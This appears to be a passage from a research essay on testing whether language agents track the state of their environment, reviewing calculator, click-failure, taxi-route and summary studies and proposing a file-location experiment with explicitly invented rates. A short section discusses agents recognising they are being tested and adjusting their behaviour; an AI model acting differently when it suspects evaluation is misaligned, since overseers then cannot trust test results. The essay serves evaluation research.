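A language agent usually has a word-for-word record of the commands it gave and the results it received, so it can often catch a contradiction by comparing two passages. An infant has no such record, and V-JEPA's record covers only a few seconds. A good test of world tracking therefore needs an event that no earlier passage contradicts outright, or one that earlier passages seem to support.

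### Wrong answers from a calculator

One approach is to give the model an observation that conflicts only with something it has to work out. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models arithmetic problems such as (2 + 3) × 5, together with the output of a broken calculator, which might return 21, 205 or −25. The right answer appeared nowhere in the prompt, so the models could not find the error by comparing passages.

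The models often copied the calculator's wrong output and made up a justification for it. When told to reason before answering, GPT-3.5 got 46% of the problems right and Command-R+ got 60%. After the researchers added a warning that the tool was sometimes wrong, these scores rose to 81% and 84%. The two models could therefore do much of the arithmetic, but without the warning they often used the calculator's output instead. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 scored 86% and 93% even without it.

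Sun and colleagues then asked the models only to accept or reject the calculator's output, using 300 wrong outputs and 300 right ones. Without a warning or a request for reasoning, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 judged 92% correctly, and Command-R judged 62% correctly. Rejections depended much more on how many characters differed from the right answer than on the size of the numerical error. For example, changing 123 to −123 adds one character and produces an error of 246, while changing it to 119 replaces two characters and produces an error of 4.

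The researchers connect this with the view that language models memorise strings of digits rather than calculate. But a model can hardly be sensitive to the distance from the right string unless it has some estimate of that string. The result is therefore evidence that the model has an expectation, even if it concerns digits more than quantities. The result has no bearing on persistence, because (2 + 3) × 5 is 25 whatever happened earlier.

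### A click that does nothing

Earlier events do matter when one of the agent's own actions fails to take effect. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated office where an agent sends chat messages to colleagues. They recorded runs and found the steps where the agent had just tried to open another person's chat. They then replaced the page that should have appeared with a copy of the previous one, so the agent had clicked on one colleague's name but a different colleague's chat was still on the screen. The researchers froze the run at this point, asked a range of models for the next action, and had another model, o4-mini, judge the answers.

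A model scored 0 if it continued as though the click had worked. Across this category of tests, which also used web-browsing tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0 in 20.5% of cases, GPT-4o in 38.5% and Llama 3.3 70B in 56.4%. In one example, the agent sent Mike Chen a message about Mark Johnson's password.

These failures don't fit either account well. An agent that tracked the world should have noticed that the wrong chat was open, but so should an agent that only compared the name on the page with the name it had clicked. One failing agent reasoned that "we should now be in a chat window with Huang Jie". It made the prediction in the belief update but did not correct it.

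Not all of the remaining answers show that the model noticed the failed click. A model that repeated its previous thought and action word for word scored 1 out of 2, because trying again is a sensible response to a failed click. But a system that only continued the pattern of the text would also repeat itself. The judge also agreed with human annotators on only 75.6% of a sample from the whole benchmark. A matched version in which the click worked would have shown how often models wrongly conclude that an action failed.

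### Improbable events and improbable wording

Researchers can also measure surprise without interpreting an agent's actions, because a language model assigns a probability to any text that might come next. The surprisal of an observation o after a history h is −log P(o | h), so less probable texts have higher surprisal. But a text can be improbable because of what it reports or how it is worded.

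To separate the two, start from the probability of an observation in the belief update, which Chattopadhayay and Halder write as a sum over hidden states. The same sum works for events. If e is an event that a text might report, then

P(o | h) = Σₑ P(e | h) · P(o | e, h)

Here P(e | h) is the probability that the event happened, and P(o | e, h) is the probability that the environment would report it in exactly these words. Now suppose that only one event, e*, fits the text. P(o | e, h) is then zero for every other event, which leaves a single term:

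P(o | h) = P(e* | h) · P(o | e*, h)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log P(o | h) = −log P(e* | h) − log P(o | e*, h)

The surprisal of a text is the surprisal of the event it reports plus the surprisal of the wording given that event. Suppose a message reports an event with a probability of 0.01, in words that have a probability of 0.5 given the event. In base 2, its surprisal is 6.64 + 1 = 7.64 bits. Another message reports an event with a probability of 0.8, but in unusual words with a probability of 0.00625 given the event. Its surprisal is also 7.64 bits (0.32 + 7.32). A researcher who recorded only the totals could not tell the unlikely event from the likely one described in unusual words.

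Often more than one event fits. "File not found" may mean that someone deleted the file, moved it or renamed its folder. For any one of these events, the exact formula has a third term:

−log P(o | h) = −log P(e | h) − log P(o | e, h) + log P(e | o, h)

The last term is zero if the text leaves no doubt about what happened and negative otherwise, so the two-term formula overstates the surprisal of an ambiguous message.

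The distinction matters for interpreting the results of ECHO, the training method that made Qwen3-8B better on average at predicting terminal output. Some of that improvement may come from learning how terminal messages are worded and laid out, which requires no knowledge of what a command did to the files.

An experimenter can remove much of the variation in wording by having a program report each state in one fixed format. But language models tend to give higher probability to strings that have already appeared in the context, whether or not they are still true. The experimenter therefore has to vary whether a string has appeared before independently of whether it is true.

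### Familiar words for an impossible state

Suppose an agent writes a file called report.txt, moves it into an empty folder called drafts, and then renames the folder to archive. The move and rename commands both succeed without printing anything, and the agent knows that nobody else can change the files. The file's path is now archive/report.txt, although neither command contained that path.

The agent first reads an old inventory of the files on an unrelated computer. The experimenter chooses whether the inventory includes the line "archive/report.txt" or "drafts/report.txt", and which of these lines appears when the agent later lists its own files. In the four resulting conditions, the listing is either true or impossible, and its wording is either familiar from the inventory or new.

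Researchers should count diagnostic reactions, such as checking whether the renaming took effect before using the file. The rates below are invented to illustrate the pattern each account predicts.

| Final listing | Wording | Reaction rate if the agent tracks the world | Reaction rate if it checks only the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| archive/report.txt (true) | Familiar | 5% | 5% |
| archive/report.txt (true) | New | 10% | 40% |
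| drafts/report.txt (impossible) | Familiar | 60% | 5% |
| drafts/report.txt (impossible) | New | 65% | 40% |

The most informative condition is the impossible listing in familiar words. Like the full swing of the drawbridge, it is familiar to the observer but impossible. If world tracking and context consistency start out equally probable, one reaction in this condition raises the probability of world tracking to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.05) = 0.92. A reaction to the impossible listing in new words raises it only to 0.62, because both accounts predict frequent reactions there. The true listing in new words, like the colour change in the *LeWorldModel* tests, measures the reaction to novelty alone.

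Real agents may partly track the world and partly check context, and the design can estimate how much they do of each. The effect of truth is the average reaction to the impossible listings minus the average reaction to the true ones. With the invented rates, it is 62.5 − 7.5 = 55 percentage points for a world tracker and zero for a context checker. The effect of wording is 5 points for the world tracker and 35 for the context checker. An agent with large effects of both kinds would be sensitive to both the state and the phrasing.

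A more capable context checker might still pass. It could have learned from many terminal sessions that a folder's old name rarely appears after a command that renames it, and would then need to compare only two lines. The test would be harder if the agent next renamed another folder from notes to drafts. A folder called drafts should then exist, so using that name would not contradict any single command. The agent would have to combine all three commands to work out that the report is not in that folder. Longer chains of moves would make memorised pairs of commands even less useful.

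In the impossible conditions, the experimenter should move the file on the disk instead of editing the listing. Otherwise the output of the agent's next command would contradict the listing and reveal the manipulation. As in *EnvOS*, the experimenter also needs to use logs to confirm that the commands ran and that the listing reached the model.

### Stored and reconstructed state

Even a perfect result on this test would not show when the agent worked out the file's location. If the commands are still in its context, the agent could work it out while reading the listing, much as CodeLlama worked out a box's contents only after the question. To find out, an experimenter could delete the commands before the listing appears and run the model from scratch on the shortened text, so that it cannot reuse stored computations. An ordinary language model would then have only its notes or a summary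 as a record of what happened.

Varying what the notes contain can separate the ability to use a stored state from the ability to reconstruct one. A note can say that the report is in archive, or it can list only the commands, so that the agent has to work out the location itself. An agent that reacts to the impossible listing only when its note gives the location can use a stored state but cannot reliably reconstruct one. If it reacts with neither note, it may not be comparing the listing with what it knows.

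Many agents already work from shortened histories. *Slipstream* (2026) describes this shortening, called compaction, as the dominant method for long tasks, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that it happens many times in one session. *KVMem* (2026) points out that if two different histories lead to the same summary, the model cannot recover the difference from the summary alone. For example, an agent whose summary mentions only that it "organised the report" has no reason to be surprised by either folder name.

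Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, measured how much agents depend on the missing text. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 84.1% of attempts at 168 AppWorld tasks with its full history, 76.8% with summaries, and 53.2% with only the most recent history. Keeping only recent history barely reduced success on easy tasks (from 97.7% to 95.9%) but cut it from 69.8% to 18.5% on hard ones. Easy tasks are therefore a poor test of whether an agent retains earlier information.

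An agent can be consistent with its context but wrong about the world. Min and Chen examined 35 failed runs by agents that used summaries. In 29, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the summary. Of these entries, 22 had no support in the environment's output and three contradicted it. In one task, a user asked the agent to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including those the friend had not asked for.

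An agent with the full history might have made some of the same mistakes, so tracing a failure to an unsupported entry doesn't prove that the entry caused it. Removing such entries is a better test. When the researchers automatically deleted entries without a source in the environment's output or the previous summary, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose by between 2.1% and 8.9%, with increases for both models tested and on both benchmarks. This suggests that the unsupported entries caused some of the failures.

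A good written record, on the other hand, can replace the history with little or no loss. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, searched for short programs that maintain such a record. After each step, the program computes

new record = φ(previous record, latest observation, latest action)

and the agent sees the new record instead of its history. The researchers tested the programs on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. The records cut the amount of text the agent read by up to 71% and 57% respectively. Success was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to +5.3.

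These tasks therefore require only a small running state, which a simple program can keep up to date. This doesn't mean that the model builds a similar state when it has the full history. The search also selected records for success on ordinary tasks, so it did not favor records that keep facts needed only after something goes wrong. An agent with such a record could complete every ordinary task but be unable to notice that a file had moved.

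### Taxi routes and forced detours

A well-studied test of whether sequence models track a state uses taxi routes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan, each beginning with an origin and a destination. The models nearly always chose a legal next turn, and probes could read the taxi's current intersection from their activations in more than 90% of cases.

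The researchers then compared pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one route is also legal after the other, so a model that tracks position should treat the two routes alike. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a model trained on shortest paths scored 0.10, and one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The four-condition test does the reverse, changing the reported state while keeping the actions the same.

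Language models had similar trouble with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined where everyone sat. But when different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and scored 0.21. This supports Chattopadhayay and Halder's argument that a language model can make different decisions after histories with the same implications, although GPT-4 is now an old model.

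The study's detour experiment left the street map unchanged but gave each of the model's turns a 1% chance of being replaced with a different legal one, which sent the taxi somewhere the model had not chosen to go. The shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% with random replacements, and to 66% when the replacements were the turns to which the model assigned the lowest probability. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* describes the detours as street closures, quoting Vafa as saying that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

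The random-walk model was far more robust. It still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the researchers replaced half of its turns at random, probably because random walks include many turns away from the destination, while shortest paths include almost none. The experiment shows that a model can succeed on familiar routes and still fail to update correctly after an unexpected move. It doesn't test whether a model can learn that a street has closed.

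In a follow-up study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined which states a model relies on when it learns something new. They trained models further on small invented tasks in which the right answer depended only on the current state, such as the position on an Othello board. A model that had learned to represent games as board positions should give the same answer for any two sequences of moves that reach the same board. Instead, the models tended to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves.

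### What internal probes add

Behaviour alone cannot show whether the random-walk model had a bad map or used a good map badly. To find out, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the model's activations in *World Modeling in Transformers*. For each intersection, they averaged the activations when the taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave them a direction in the model's activation space that represents each intersection. Using these directions, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

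The model might not use the position that can be read from its activations to make decisions, so the researchers also edited that position. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves. When the taxi was at one intersection, they subtracted the direction representing it from the activations and added the direction representing the other. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the correct move for the substituted intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when they used random intersections. This is strong evidence that the model uses the representation to choose its moves.

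The transformer also keeps a running record of its position instead of recalculating it from the list of turns. Erasing its internal record of recent positions impaired its estimate of the current one, but erasing the past moves did not. CodeLlama did not keep a running record in the box experiments.

The failures came mostly from losing track of position on long, unusual routes, when the signal for the correct intersection weakened and signals for others interfered. In the test with pairs of routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct shared intersection after both routes in all 146 pairs they inspected, including 94 that had failed the test. When they added the correct position's direction after every move, success on the hardest detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. They also found that intersections with the same legal moves have similar representations, so the grouping that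 Vafa and colleagues observed in Othello can exist alongside an accurate map.

The earlier criticism holds up better for the models trained on shortest paths. The same method reached 90% accuracy at only 12.7% of intersections for one of them, and at 17.1% for a model trained on slightly varied shortest paths. These models did track the destination's direction, which helps explain how they planned good routes with a poor map.

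Probes are harder to use on a language agent. Beckmann and colleagues knew every possible position in advance, and Manhattan's streets never changed, but an agent's environment has no complete list of possible states. Researchers therefore have to decide which facts to look for and may miss the one the agent relies on. Vafa and colleagues add that several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and a standard probe cannot show which one the model uses. Editing a representation can show that it matters, but only for the decisions that researchers test.

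Within a narrow experiment, however, probes could show when a model works something out, which behaviour cannot. In the file test, researchers could train a probe on other runs to read the report's location from the model's activations, then apply it just before the listing appears. If the probe reads "archive" at that point, the model probably worked out the location in advance. If the probe can read the location only after the listing appears, the model may have reconstructed it. Changing the location in the activations to "drafts" should then make the agent react to the true listing and accept the impossible one. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, the probe may have found information that the agent doesn't use.

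### Suspicion of being tested

An impossible listing looks like something an experimenter would arrange, so an agent may conclude that it is being tested. Engländer and colleagues found no written suspicion of a trap in their solution-injection runs, but an agent could recognise a test without suspecting a trap. The three models were also less capable than current ones, so the result provides little reassurance about newer agents.

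A suspicious agent might check everything more often. The warnings in *Tools Fail* had this effect on GPT-3.5 and Command-R, which began to reject many correct outputs along with the wrong ones. In the four-condition test, the experimenter could detect this general wariness because it would also raise the reaction rate for the true listings.

An agent might notice the impossible listing, decide it was part of the exercise and carry on. This would be harder to detect, because the agent would behave like one that checks only for familiar wording. Giving the change an ordinary cause that the agent can discover, such as backup software that restored an old folder, should make this less likely. The agent would then have to know that such software was running, and the old folder name would be unexpected but not impossible. Keeping such changes rare would also help, since an agent that meets one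 in every task has good reason to suspect an experimenter.

### Environments that contradict themselves

The environment may also violate expectations by accident. Some developers use a language model to simulate an agent's tools because this takes less work than building real ones. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately seven models could do this. For each of 400 tool calls, they gave the model the current state of the environment and the tool's code, and asked for the tool's response and the resulting changes to the state.

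Every model got the resulting state right at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when a call changed something. An agent would not see many of the errors at first. For four of the models, when a call should have made at least three changes and the model got the new state wrong, its response to the agent was still exactly right in 50% to 64% of cases.

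These figures overstate the number of errors that would confuse an agent, because the scoring required an exact match and some values, such as clock times, were impossible to predict. The models also had their reasoning modes off. But the test was easier than ordinary simulation in one important way, because the models received the correct current state before every call and did not have to remember their own earlier changes.

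In the file test, such a simulator might confirm that it had renamed the folder but keep the old name in its records. Its next listing would show drafts/report.txt, even in a run meant to contain no violation. An agent would be right to investigate, but the experimenter would record the investigation as a false alarm. Enough of these errors would hide a real difference between the conditions. A real file system, or a conventional program whose state the experimenter can inspect, avoids most of this problem.

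Contradictions during training could have a more lasting effect. An agent trained in simulations where folders often regain their old names for no reason should learn to expect such changes. If it later showed no surprise at the impossible listing, it might still have tracked the folder correctly but learned that names can change back on their own.
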